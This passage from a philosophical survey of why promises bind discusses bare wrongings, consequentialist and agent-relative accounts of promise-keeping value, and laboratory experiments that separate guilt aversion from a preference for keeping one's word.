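Shiffrin has a second explanation of why promises bind, closer to Friedrich and Southwood's. A promisor invites trust, and it is wrong to invite trust and then act against the invitation, even if the other person never trusted the promisor. If people like the Pal couldn't bind themselves until others believed them, they could never keep a promise to show that they had changed. Shiffrin thinks it would be unduly harsh to exclude people from promising because of an imperfect past.

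### Promises to do pointless things

If a promise binds because of what the promisor did, it might bind even when keeping it would do nobody any good. Suppose Yuri promises Zora he will count the blades of grass in his garden, and both know there is no reason to do this. Owens says Yuri would wrong Zora by not counting them. He calls this a *bare wronging*, a wrong that harms no further interest. As Owens describes Zora's interest in authority, the breach doesn't harm that either, because it is an interest in having the right to decide, and she still has the right when Yuri ignores it.

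In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind deny that there are bare wrongings. They argue that every valid promise has a point, which is a reason, independent of the promise, to do the promised act for the promisee's sake. The promisor communicates this reason, often without stating it, and her promise strengthens it and protects it from some competing reasons, as on Raz's view. Without such a reason, the promise has nothing to strengthen.

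Their main argument is that this explains several features of ordinary promises. A woman who promises to meet a man outside a pub at eight has to stay for a drink, because the point was to spend the evening together. A man who promises his children that he will stop smoking and then has a cigarette at a party should still avoid smoking afterwards, because his health is still at stake. But a woman who promised her partner fidelity and destroyed the relationship with an affair doesn't owe that partner celibacy after they separate. These cases are harder to explain if a promise simply creates a reason to do whatever the promisor said she would do.

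They also argue from differences in how strongly promises bind. A promise to pass on someone's regards adds very little obligation, while a promise to an imprisoned friend to look after her daughter adds a great deal. If every promise added the same amount of obligation, none could add more than the weakest does. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Promised act | Reason without the promise | Promise multiplies by 3 | Promise adds 2 | Promise multiplies by 3 and adds 1 |
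|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the grass | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pass on regards | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Look after the daughter | 100 | 300 | 102 | 301 |

Multiplying gives much more plausible results than adding, and is close to Ross's formula, with its multiplier *n*. But the last column fits the two ordinary promises just as well and still gives Yuri a slight obligation, so the varying strength of promises doesn't rule out weak bare wrongings. Riedener and Schwind would object that the mixed rule is more complicated, and that it doesn't explain what someone owes when doing exactly what she promised is no longer the best way to serve the point.

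Riedener and Schwind's examples of promises that lose their point are quite persuasive. In one, Leo promises Karen a model ship for her collection. She then loses all interest in models and would leave the ship in her attic, but insists on having it anyway. They say that Leo may ignore her. Raz seems to have thought otherwise. In one of his cases, a son promises his father never to smoke, and the father, who doesn't care whether he smokes, accepts only to strengthen the son's resolve. As Faggion reads Raz, the promise binds until the father releases his son, even if nobody benefits from it. Faggion disagrees, because the father says he sees no value in his son's keeping it.

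The father probably ought to release his son from the promise, but that doesn't mean the son is free before he does. If promisors could decide for themselves when a promise had lost its point, promisees would lose much of the protection that Raz thought promises gave them. This is a good reason for the son to ask first, but a weaker reason to think he wrongs his father by breaking the promise if he has asked and his father refused only because he could.

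Riedener and Schwind go further and say that Yuri hasn't even made a promise. They think nobody can promise an act while admitting that it has no point, just as nobody can assert that it will snow while admitting he is only guessing. Owens holds that a promise can give an act a point when nothing else does. If you promised to go on holiday with someone, it makes sense to go because you promised, even if you see no other point in going. But he leaves open whether every promise gives at least some reason to think that one *ought* to keep it. So he can say that Yuri would wrong Zora without saying that Yuri ought to spend his afternoon counting grass.

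These disputed promises are rare, because Riedener and Schwind allow that a harmless wish can itself be a reason. If Zora really wanted Yuri to count the grass, his promise to do it could bind him. Brendan wanted Alyssa to post the bad airline review, so her promise wasn't pointless in their sense. Rejecting bare wrongings also doesn't make the obligation forward-looking. On their view, Alyssa has some reason to respect Brendan's wish even without a promise, but only her past promise strengthens that reason into an obligation.

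Riedener and Schwind suggest that Owens could accept a weaker power, one that strengthens reasons but can't create them from nothing. Faggion answers that this is no longer a normative power in the full sense, which requires that a person's will itself make something a reason. This is largely a dispute about what to call the power, because even in the weaker version Alyssa changes what she owes Brendan by deciding to bind herself and telling him so.

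### The interests behind the power

Raz, Owens and Shiffrin all justify the power to promise by what it does for people. But as with Rawls's practice, those future benefits do not ground the duty to keep a particular promise.

But Smart's complaint about rule worship applies here too. If the power matters only because it generally serves people's interests, it is unclear why anyone should respect it when keeping a promise serves none of them. Raz's later account is especially vulnerable, because it makes the strength of each promise depend on the value of the assurance it gives. Shiffrin has a better answer, because for her the value of the power lies in treating people as equals. If Ben ignores the right he gave Ann whenever he thinks he knows better, he takes back the decision he gave her, even if his judgement is good. This answer doesn't depend on the results of Ben's choice, so it will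 hardly satisfy someone who thinks only results matter.

Owens raises another difficulty for his own account. The interest in authority is an interest in being able to impose obligations, so he can't describe it without using words like "right" and "obligation". This resembles the circle in Scanlon's account but is less damaging. Before the driver owes him a lift, the friend can already want the authority to require one. Her obligation begins only when she promises, so explaining it by his interest doesn't assume that it already exists.

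Even so, Owens has not explained obligation in terms of anything more basic. Raz doubted both that promisees have this interest and that morality would protect it if they did. A promisee can only refuse or cancel a promise, which gives her little control over what it requires, and a wish for power over someone else doesn't obviously deserve moral support. Owens's best evidence for the interest is the driver who is happy to give a lift but hates being obliged to give one. She does seem to care who has the right to decide. But she minds because she already believes that a promise would bind her, and Hume asked how her words could do that.

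## Breaking one promise to prevent two others

Consequentialists may not need a special power to promise. They could say that a kept promise itself makes the outcome better, apart from avoiding the disappointment and lost trust that a breach causes.

Giving promise-keeping a value of its own, *v*, could reverse the consequentialist's verdict in Ross's example, where keeping a promise brings the promisee, A, 1,000 units of good and breaking it brings someone else, B, 1,001. Keeping the promise is then worth 1,000 + *v*, which is more than 1,001 whenever *v* is greater than 1. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, adds that he would keep his promise if breaking it did exactly as much good. Any positive *v* gives that result too.

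Ross could raise the benefit to B until breaking the promise again produced more good. But he agrees that a large enough benefit to others justifies breaking a promise, so this is an objection only if *v* is too small. If *n*, his multiplier for promised benefits, is again 5, the promise to A counts as 5,000, and the consequentialist can match this by setting *v* at 4,000. If *v* always grows in proportion to the promised benefit, the two theories agree about every choice between keeping a single promise and doing good elsewhere. Orsi (2012) similarly argues in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* that if breaking a promise is bad in itself, that badness belongs in Ross's sum, and the total may then favour keeping the promise.

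It matters a little whether we call keeping a promise good or breaking one bad. If every kept promise adds value to the world, Abbey can improve the world each morning by promising a neighbour to tie her own shoelaces and then tying them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, A. C. Ewing held in 1948 that breaking a promise is intrinsically bad. On his view, the shoelace promises add no value. But once someone has promised, breaking the promise is worse than keeping it by *v* on both views.

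### Whether a kept promise is a good

Ross thought that paying a debt is in itself "no addition to the sum of values in the universe", and that only a good motive could give it intrinsic value. The philosopher H. W. B. Joseph replied in 1931 that a duty to do something seems irrational if neither the act nor its results have any value.

Orsi finds Ross's reasons inconclusive. In 1930 Ross held that someone who has promised to return a book does his duty only if the book arrives, however carefully or carelessly he packed it. On that view the result is part of the act, so if the result is good, it is hard to see why the act couldn't be good too. By 1939 Ross thought that our duty is only to set ourselves to bring the result about. But setting oneself to do something is a mental activity, and Ross believed that mental states can be good. These arguments don't prove that kept promises are good.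 Orsi advises consequentialists to rest that claim on intuition, since complicated accounts of where the value comes from are less likely to succeed.

Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, counts a kept promise as a consequence, though not a causal one. If a borrower repays a loan as he promised, the repayment causes the lender's relief, but it doesn't cause the promise to be kept, because repaying is keeping it. Pettit also values fidelity, which the borrower shows only if he repays *because* he promised. A consequentialist borrower is supposed to aim at the best outcome, but he can still act from fidelity and think about the wider outcome only when something seems wrong. Pettit compares him to a man guarding a door who reads a book but will look up if he hears a noise. Ross's plain man, who thinks more of the past than of the future when he keeps a promise, could therefore be a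 good consequentialist.

As Liberman reports, Pettit had already suggested in 2018 that promise-keeping might be an intrinsic good, and Peter Railton objected. Railton thinks that consequentialists explain what is morally right in terms of non-moral goods, such as pleasure and friendship. He argues that keeping a promise is good only insofar as it shows moral qualities like integrity or loyalty. If he is right, adding *v* to the outcome includes a moral good in what is supposed to explain moral rightness.

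Liberman mentions two replies. One is that consequentialism requires people to *promote* values but doesn't limit which values these are. This keeps *v* but gives up on explaining morality in terms of something outside it. The other reply traces *v* to non-moral goods such as trust between strangers or cooperation in groups. This seems to me self-defeating, because Alyssa's secret promise to post an airline review builds no trust and helps no group, so *v* would be zero in the very kind of case for which consequentialists needed it.

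### Whose promise it is

Even with *v* in the outcome, competing promises pose a problem. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, describes Abbey, who has made a promise to Abe. If she keeps it, Bertha will break a similar promise to Bert, and Carla will break one to Carl. If Abbey breaks hers, the other two will keep theirs. To fill in the story, suppose that all three women have promised to help their friends move house on Saturday. Bertha and Carla would rather go to the beach, and Abbey can change their minds only by spending the day with them. Each friend has plenty of other helpers, so nothing is at stake except the promises.

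If Abbey breaks her promise, she loses *v* and saves 2*v*, so a consequentialist who values promise-keeping in general must tell her to break it. Making *v* larger doesn't change this. If *v* is 4,000, she loses 4,000 and saves 8,000. Yet most people would say that she should go and help Abe, and that what Bertha and Carla do is up to them.

This result comes from ignoring whose promise is whose. The past still matters, because the score depends on what all three women promised. Philosophers call a value *neutral* if it gives everyone the same aim, and Pettit insists that only neutral values determine what is right, since he thinks morality must take everyone's point of view. He says that urging other people to be faithful is a less reliable way to promote fidelity than being faithful oneself, and that the two hardly conflict. In Abbey's case they do conflict, and his view seems to require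 her to let Abe down.

A neutral ranking leads to a contradiction if it counts two breaches by other people as better than one's own. Howard (2022) sets out this contradiction for killing, following Mark Schroeder, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*. Let *A* be the outcome in which only Abbey breaks her promise, *BC* the outcome in which only Bertha and Carla break theirs, and so on. Suppose that Carla could face the same choice as Abbey.

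1. *BC* is better than *A*, since Abbey should keep her promise.
2. *A* is better than *AB*, since one breach is better than two.
3. *AB* is better than *C*, since Carla should keep her promise when she faces the choice.
4. *C* is better than *BC*, again because one breach is better than two.

So *BC* is better than itself, which is impossible.

Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have proposed a neutral solution, which Portmore describes. They treat a breach committed *in order to prevent other breaches* as especially bad, no matter who commits it. Abbey's breach in *A* is one of these, so they can deny that *A* is better than *AB*. But their proposal has trouble when all the promises belong to one person.

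### Value relative to the promisor

The more usual repair is to let the value of an outcome differ from person to person. In *The Value of Making and Keeping Promises* (2011), Smith argues that the special values produced by making promises explain how they oblige us, and that even opponents of consequentialism are committed to this view. Liberman explains that these values are agent-relative. Smith objects that an agent-neutral view leaves people's obligations with no special connection to their own promises. Smith thinks "valuable" always means valuable *to* someone, so Abbey's keeping her word can have a value for her that it lacks for Bertha.

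The table shows how the two outcomes score if only a person's own breaches count for her.

| Outcome | Neutral score | Score for Abbey | Score for Bertha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey keeps her promise, Bertha and Carla break theirs | −2*v* | 0 | −*v* |
| Abbey breaks her promise, Bertha and Carla keep theirs | −*v* | −*v* | 0 |

Abbey should now help Abe. The contradiction disappears because "better for Abbey to bring about" and "better for Carla to bring about" are different relations. However, a bystander who uses the neutral score should hope that Abbey does the wrong thing.

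Many philosophers think this gives up what made consequentialism attractive, the idea that it can never be wrong to do what is best. It is also unclear what relative value is. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, reviews Mark Schroeder's criticisms. The value can't be what is good *for* Abbey, who may gain nothing from her Saturday. It can't be whatever she values either, or she could escape the obligation by ceasing to care. James Dreier and others answer that "relative value" is a theoretical term like "electron", which gets its meaning from its role in the theory. That may make the term intelligible, but nobody finds a theoretical term compelling before accepting the theory.

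Schuessler also worries that relative value makes Abbey too concerned with her own moral purity. He suggests that we value everyone's truthfulness equally and hold each person accountable mainly for her own. For promises, this means that Bertha's breach is as bad as Abbey's, but Bertha is the one accountable for it. I find this more natural than saying that the badness changes from person to person. But neither proposal yet explains why Abe is the one who can complain if Abbey stays away, or why only he can release her.

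### Breaking a promise now to keep two later

Portmore takes another example from a 2009 paper by Lopez and colleagues. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but finds that he can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. Portmore thinks Joe should break his promise to Mark, and the agent-relative score supports this, since Joe loses *v* but avoids losing 2*v*. But if David had made the promises to Bill and Frank, and could keep them only if Joe broke his promise to Mark, Portmore thinks Joe should help Mark. Dougherty and Setiya can't easily distinguish these cases, because in both Joe would break one promise to prevent other breaches.

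But Joe's predicament is not a very good test, because he can't keep all three promises, and anyone who accepts Ross's view can say that two obligations outweigh one. Suppose instead that he could help all three, but knows that after a day with Mark's furniture he will be so fed up that he will stay at home when Bill and Frank need him. If he skips Mark's move, he will help the other two, so the count still favours breaking the promise to Mark. Yet Mark could fairly object that he shouldn't lose Joe's help because of Joe's own laziness.

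In a note on a similar problem about using people merely as means, Portmore says that a person who could act well both today and tomorrow should act well today, because that is part of the best course open to him. By the same reasoning, Joe should keep his promise to Mark. The value of each outcome stays the same, but the verdict changes because we compare what Joe could do over the whole week, not what he would in fact do.

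Another answer is to count only the breach that Joe would commit *now*. An example of Frances Kamm's about killing gives this some support. A man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots someone else and puts the body over it. Most people think he may not shoot, even though he will have killed five people instead of one if he doesn't. Howard quotes an earlier article in which Portmore grants that the rankings may have to be relative to time as well as to agents.

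The problem with time-relative value is that the ranking of Joe's two courses of action changes during the week. Suppose Mark moves on Monday, and Bill and Frank move on Tuesday. If only that day's breaches count on each day, the two courses of action score as follows.

| What Joe does | Score on Sunday | Score on Monday | Score on Tuesday | Score on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps Mark, then lets Bill and Frank down | 0 | 0 | −2*v* | 0 |
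| Lets Mark down, then helps Bill and Frank | 0 | −*v* | 0 | 0 |

On Sunday Joe has no reason to prefer either plan. On Monday he should help Mark, and on Tuesday he should wish that he hadn't, though he has learned nothing new. By Wednesday neither breach counts, so this value can't explain why he should apologise to anyone.

A gentler version gives every breach some weight. Suppose a breach counts 10 for Joe if he would commit it now, 6 if he would commit it later, and 1 if someone else would commit it. He should then break a promise today to prevent two later breaches of his own, which total 12, but not to prevent two by other people, which total 2. These weights are my own, but they fit Portmore's view that one may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so prevents five similar breaches of one's own later, or a million by others. Joe's ranking still changes over time. If he can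 keep only one of his promises, to help Mark on Monday or Bill on Tuesday, then on Monday he should prefer to let Bill down, and on Tuesday he should prefer to have let Mark down.

### Howard's first-person outcomes

Howard tries to give Abbey the right answer with a single neutral ranking. On his view, an outcome includes how the person choosing thinks of it. He illustrates this with Lois Lane, who can make one phone call to save the world and doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She gives Superman's arrival a value of 10 and Clark's a value of 1. She thinks whichever man she rings has a 99% chance of coming, and that otherwise the other will. Ringing Superman scores 9.9 + 0.01 = 9.91, and ringing Clark scores 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09. The same man will turn up either way, but it seems right that she should ring Superman.

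Abbey can likewise think "I break my promise", while others can think only "Abbey breaks her promise". These describe the same event, but Howard counts them as different outcomes, and the first-person one is an option only for her. He can therefore hold, without contradiction, that "I break my promise" ranks below two breaches by other people in everyone's ranking. He compares this to two diners who may agree completely about which dishes are good but order different ones because the waiter gave one a menu of soups and the other a menu of sandwiches.

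Howard admits that this value is odd, and claims only that it is coherent and no odder than the idea that my own wrongs concern me in a special way. He also notes that his theory and the agent-relative one are nearly two ways of writing the same thing, since the agent-relative theory varies the ranking from person to person while his varies what they rank. He sets aside breaches at different times, but thinks the word "now" would need much the same treatment as "I".

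Howard's version faces a further difficulty with promises. The driver in the earlier example clearly remembers promising her friend a lift. In one situation she is right and in the other she is mistaken, but in both she thinks of driving off as "I break my promise". If outcomes differ only when she thinks of them differently, Howard seems to have to give the same verdict in both situations. His version protects Abbey's special concern with her own promises only by making it depend on what she now believes she promised.

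### Restating any theory

Smith's and Howard's proposals belong to a larger project that philosophers call *consequentializing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple way to do this for any moral theory. Philosophers count an act as part of its own outcome, then rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. For a theory based on the Ten Commandments, outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment rank highest. The restated theory forbids choosing an outcome when a higher-ranked one is available, so it permits exactly the same acts as the original.

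People do this for different reasons. Dreier wants to show that the contrast between consequentialist theories and others is empty, like the contrast between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to duties when the facts are uncertain. If Abbey thinks there is a 30% chance that she promised to help Abe, and *v* is 10, she can count staying away as an expected loss of 3. She can't work out how to deal with such doubts from the rule "keep your promises" alone.

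Portmore has the more ambitious aim of finding the true theory. He adjusts his judgements about what people should prefer and what they should do until they fit together, rather than using the recipe. He argues that even those who believe in strict rules need such preferences. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, and this makes sense only if keeping it was one of her aims. He thinks that once we accept such aims, a separate rule against breaking promises adds nothing.

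Campbell Brown has shown that the recipe doesn't always work. Suppose Abbey has promised to be in two places at noon, and a theory holds that whatever she does is wrong. The recipe must then rank each of her options below another. But if she has a finite number of options and the ranking isn't circular, at least one option has nothing above it. Martin Peterson accepts circular rankings to avoid this problem, while Dreier rejects any theory on which every option is wrong. Brown also denies that agent-relative theories give everyone a single good to maximise, since they give each person something different to maximise.

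Ross can avoid Brown's dilemma because he thinks Abbey does right if she keeps the weightier promise, though she owes something to the other promisee. For promises, a more important loss is that the recipe preserves only verdicts about which acts are permissible. A ranking can place Abbey's breach at the bottom without representing that it wrongs Abe in particular.

The recipe's flexibility is also a reason to distrust it. The Encyclopedia points out that a Kantian could restate utilitarianism by claiming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure, but nobody would conclude from this that Bentham was a Kantian. Schuessler draws a comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy, which for centuries predicted the positions of the stars as well as its sun-centred rival but explained them less well. Brad Hooker, in a passage Liberman quotes, complains that consequentialists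 who add enough kinds of value to match every common judgement end up "explaining very little".

E. F. Carritt and Ross objected more specifically that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break them, so the badness can't explain the wrongness. Consequentialists like Portmore reply that all intentional action aims at some end, so reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. This is plausible when the end is relieving pain, since we can say why relief is worth having before we know what anyone ought to do. It is harder to say why Abbey should prefer one kept promise of her own to two kept by other people. Portmore answers that people have a special responsibility for their own actions and promises. That may well be true, but it explains her preference by what she has undertaken to do.

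Portmore allows this order of explanation. On his account, the duty not to use people merely as means ultimately comes from the value of persons, and the agent's preference is only an intermediate step. Abbey's preference could likewise be an intermediate step between her promise to Abe and her duty to help him, in which case the duty would still ultimately come from the promise.

Outside Howard's version, the outcome contains a kept promise only if someone really made one. Apart from any other effects, a lift home scores *v* more than staying away if the driver promised it, but not otherwise. So the consequentialist who adds *v* is using a history utility, which scores past acts along with what follows them. The lift gets its extra value from the driver's past promise. She does look ahead, because she can still keep or break the promise, but Ross could agree with that, since a promise is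 always about something the promisor has yet to do.

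## Laboratory games in which partners are switched

Economists also subtract utility for breaking a promise, but they do so to predict what people will do, and they test the predictions by paying people to play games. Suppose someone keeps a promise to a stranger although nobody can make her and nobody will hear about it. She may dislike falling short of what the stranger expects or dislike going back on her word. Economists model each motive with a different utility function.

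### Guilt aversion and keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game between two anonymous students, a recipient and a decider. The recipient can stop the game, in which case each of them gets $5, or leave the outcome to the decider. The decider can then take $14 and leave him nothing, or roll a die. If she rolls, she gets $10, and he gets nothing on a one and $12 on any other number, which averages $10. A recipient who ends up with nothing can't tell whether she took the money or rolled a one.

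A decider who cares only about money takes the $14. Under *guilt aversion*, her utility is her money minus a cost that grows with how far she leaves the recipient below what she thinks he expected:

*U* = *m* − *γ* × max(0, *E* − *y*).

Here *m* is her money, *y* is what her choice gives him on average, *E* is what she thinks he expected, and *γ* is her sensitivity to guilt. If she thinks he put the probability of her rolling at *τ*, then *E* is 10*τ*, and taking the money is worth 14 − 10*γτ* to her. She rolls if this is less than 10. Suppose *γ* is 0.6. If she thinks he was 80% confident that she would roll, taking the money is worth 9.2 to her, so she rolls. If she thinks he was 50% confident, taking the money is worth 11, so she takes it.

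If she has a preference for keeping her word, her utility is her money minus a fixed cost *c* if she promised and did not perform:

*U* = *m* − *c* × *p* × *b*,

where *p* is 1 if she promised to roll and 0 if she didn't, and *b* is 1 if she takes the money and 0 if she rolls. After a promise, taking the money is worth 14 − *c*, so she rolls if *c* is more than 4, whatever he expects. If she made no promise, she takes the money.

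The guilt function depends on beliefs. A promise affects it only by raising *τ*, and anything else that raised *τ* as much would have the same effect. The word-keeping function depends on a past act, regardless of what the recipient expects. It is the history utility from the driver's case, applied to the die game.

### Messages before the game

In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment in Santa Barbara, 44% of deciders rolled when nobody could send messages, and 67% rolled when the decider could first write to the recipient. When the recipient wrote to the decider instead, only 39% rolled. In two further treatments, which raised the payment for stopping to $7, 25% of deciders rolled when they could not write and 49% rolled when they could. Across both treatments in which deciders could write, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

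The experimenters also paid deciders for correctly guessing how likely recipients thought the decider was to roll. In the $5 treatment with the decider's messages, deciders who rolled guessed 73% on average, and those who took the money guessed 45%. Guilt aversion predicts a difference like this.

It doesn't so easily explain why promisors behaved so differently from the other deciders. Deciders who promised guessed 63% on average, and the others guessed 55%. By the formula above, a decider who guesses 63% rolls if her *γ* is above 0.63, and one who guesses 55% rolls if hers is above 0.73. The difference in beliefs would therefore change the choices only of people whose *γ* is between those two values, yet promisors rolled far more often. Either a great many people are in that narrow range, or the promisors differed in something besides their beliefs.

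Charness and Dufwenberg object, among other things, that a fixed cost of lying can't explain why so many people roll without having said anything, and that it seems to imply that poker players should feel bad about bluffing. But the first objection shows only that people also have other motives, and someone who bluffs at poker isn't giving anyone her word. A later result of theirs is harder to reconcile with the word-keeping function. In *Broken Promises* (2008), they replaced free messages with a single ready-made promise that the decider could send or not. Players then behaved much as they did without messages, though a fixed cost of lying should apply to a ready-made promise too. Perhaps players did not regard sending the standard message as really giving their word.

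Deciders might also have kept their promises because the experimenters could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure designed to rule this out. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

### Vanberg's switch

Guesses and choices may also be correlated because people tend to think that others can predict them. A decider who is going to roll anyway will then guess that the recipient expects it. To find out whether the expectation or the promise makes deciders roll, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other.

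In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) did this with 192 students in Jena, who each played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. Two players first exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they became the decider. One of them, chosen at random, then became the decider and had the same choice as before, but in euros. The recipient had no choice to make. In half of the pairs, the computer also replaced the recipient with one from another pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the messages her new recipient had received from his former partner. The recipient knew only that there was a 50% chance of a switch.

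A recipient who was promised something therefore has the same expectations whether or not his partner has been switched, and the decider knows this. If she cares only about his expectations, she should treat him the same way whether she or another player made him the promise. If she cares about keeping her word, her promise should matter only when she faces the person she gave it to. This comparison is close to the matched futures described earlier, because the payments and the recipient's expectations are the same in both situations and the main difference is who made the promise.

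Deciders who had made a promise and still had the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a recipient who had received one from someone else rolled 54% of the time, although they thought their recipients expected nearly as much. The first group rolled more often in all six sessions. Switched promisors rolled almost as often, 52% of the time, when the new recipient had received no promise, even though they thought these recipients expected less.

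The switch also separated people who had just been chatting, but the conversation alone doesn't seem to have made deciders kinder to their original partner. In Vanberg's data, deciders who had made no promise rolled 52% of the time with their original partner and 54% with a new one. However, only about a fifth of deciders made no promise, and they may have been less friendly to begin with.

Vanberg's result counts against guilt aversion but not against Scanlon's Principle F, because a switched decider didn't create her new recipient's expectation. So the result is evidence against a purely forward-looking motive, but we can't tell from it whether people care about the promise itself or about expectations they are responsible for.

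### An unreliable device

To separate these two possibilities, an experimenter has to keep promisor and promisee together and change what the promisee expects. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, did this with 280 students in Los Angeles. The decider sent a message, and the recipient chose whether to go on. The computer then selected a device that determined whether the decider could pay the recipient anything. She had a 5/6 chance of being able to pay with the reliable device and a 1/6 chance with the unreliable one. Both players learned which device they had, but only the decider learned whether she could pay. After sending the same promise, a decider who could pay might therefore face a recipient who expected a lot or one who expected hardly anything.

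The promisor could give her recipient up to $12, in steps of $3, and each step cost her $1. Promisors who could pay gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The promisors thought their recipients expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. Expectations therefore had only a small effect, as a fall of $5.90 in expectations reduced gifts by 60 cents.

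Among deciders who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose *conditional* guilt aversion, in which a person minds disappointing someone only if she made him a promise. In its simplest form, this multiplies the guilt term by *p*:

*U* = *m* − *p* × *γ* × max(0, *E* − *y*).

This function depends on a past act as well as a belief. When Ederer and Stremitzer fitted a version of it to data from 104 deciders, they estimated that slightly under half had no sensitivity to guilt.

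The evidence for making guilt conditional on having promised is weaker than it first looks. The reliable device raised gifts by about 5% of the full amount among promisors, and by about 2% among those who sent no message or only chatted. The effect on promisors differed statistically significantly from the effect on those who sent no message, but not from the effect on those who only chatted. Deciders also chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have cared more about others' expectations.

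### Two experiments in Rome

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both who had made the promise, as Vanberg had, and what the promisee expected, as Ederer and Stremitzer had. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome but changed the chance of a switch to either 25% or 75%, which they announced after the players had exchanged messages. When a switch was unlikely, recipients who had received a promise were more confident that the decider would roll, and deciders expected them to be.

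These higher expectations did not make deciders keep their own promises more often. They rolled 51% of the time when expectations were high and 58% when they were low, not a significant difference. But switched promisors facing someone else's promisee rolled 47% of the time when expectations were high and 28% when they were low. This is almost the opposite of what conditional guilt aversion predicts, since expectations mattered only when the decider had not made the promise herself.

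From these figures, it looks as if either having made the promise or facing high expectations was enough to get about half of the promisors to roll, and having both added nothing. But the 47% comes from only 47 decisions. And where promisors did roll more often for their own promisee, the difference appeared only in the second half of the session.

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2020) reports a second Rome experiment, with 226 students. The experiment returned to the original trust game, in which the recipient first decides whether to go on and only the decider can write, and added Vanberg's switch, which occurred with a 50% chance. This time promisors treated another player's promisee almost the same as their own. The table shows how often deciders who had promised to roll did so in each switching experiment.

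| Experiment | For her own promisee | For another player's promisee | For someone who received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena, two-way messages | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Rome, two-way messages, low expectations | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Rome, two-way messages, high expectations | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Rome, one-way messages | 74% | 70% | 59% |

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues conclude that Vanberg tested informal agreements, not one-sided promises. His players exchanged messages before either knew who would decide, so they could agree that each would roll if the other would. People may want to honour such an agreement whatever the other side expects, but may keep a one-sided promise mainly to avoid disappointing someone.

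This is a reasonable suggestion, but the experiment changed the game as well as the messages. In the trust game, every recipient a decider faces has given up a guaranteed payment to go on, whereas Vanberg's recipients risked nothing. A promisor may feel she owes something to anyone who took that risk because of a promise like hers. The last row of the table is also compatible with a modest preference for keeping one's word. With about 300 decisions in the comparison, a gap as large as Vanberg's 19 points would probably have shown up, but a gap of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

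An agreement is also a past act by the players, so if people honour agreements regardless of expectations, their motive is still backward-looking. On the past-act account, it would be strange for an exchanged promise to motivate people when a one-sided promise doesn't, because both give the promisee a right.

### Whether expectations matter only to promisors

In the one-way game of the Rome switching experiments, promisors rolled more often for another player's promisee than for someone who had received no promise. Deciders who had made no promise did not, rolling 31% and 39% of the time in the two cases. In the two-way game, higher expectations affected switched deciders only if they had made a promise. Since these promisors were no longer paired with the person they had promised, their own promise can hardly explain why the new recipient's expectations mattered to them. It seems more likely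 that people who care about expectations are also more willing to promise.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding who promises. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) asked people to imagine telling a seller that they would buy her product later. Some read that they had promised, and others read that they had described a plan and said it was not a promise. Each person then read one of three versions of what the seller expected: she was certain they would buy, thought the chance was fifty-fifty, or was certain they wouldn't. They then learned of a cheaper seller and estimated how likely they were to buy from the first one.

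Mischkowski and colleagues combine the rival motives in one utility function. In simplified form, the cost of not buying is

*αe* + *p*(*β* + *γe*),

where *e* is the seller's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *p* is 1 after a promise and 0 otherwise. The *α* term is ordinary guilt aversion, *β* is the fixed cost of breaking one's word, and *γ* is the extra weight that expectations get after a promise. They call the three attitudes compassionate, Kantian and Scanlonian. They found evidence of all three, so expectations mattered even to people who had promised nothing, but mattered more to those who had.

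The *β* effect matters most to the philosophical dispute. People who had promised to buy said they were more likely to do so, even when the seller was certain they wouldn't. The Profligate Pal is in the same situation, because his lender doesn't believe him, and people's answers fit the view that he still owes the money. However, they were only predicting their own behaviour, with no money at stake, and some may have reported what they thought they ought to do.

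Other experiments test whether a promise matters if the other person never receives it. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, had 108 deciders write messages and delivered only half of them. Deciders who had written a promise cooperated 59% of the time if it was delivered and 39% if it wasn't. Among those who had written something else or nothing, the rates were 45% and 11%. Writing a promise may commit people even if nobody reads it, or people who were going to cooperate anyway may be more likely to promise. The second explanation fits the results of a later control treatment, in which deciders could not make promises and average cooperation was no lower.

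Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found that promises affected behavior only if they were delivered. They took this as evidence against the view that people keep promises out of a desire to make their actions consistent with their words. The finding is not evidence against the past-act account, because an undelivered promise gives the promisee no right. In a second experiment, some promises arrived only after the recipient had chosen whether to trust the decider, so he could not rely on them in making that choice. These late promises still had some effect, but less than promises that arrived in time.

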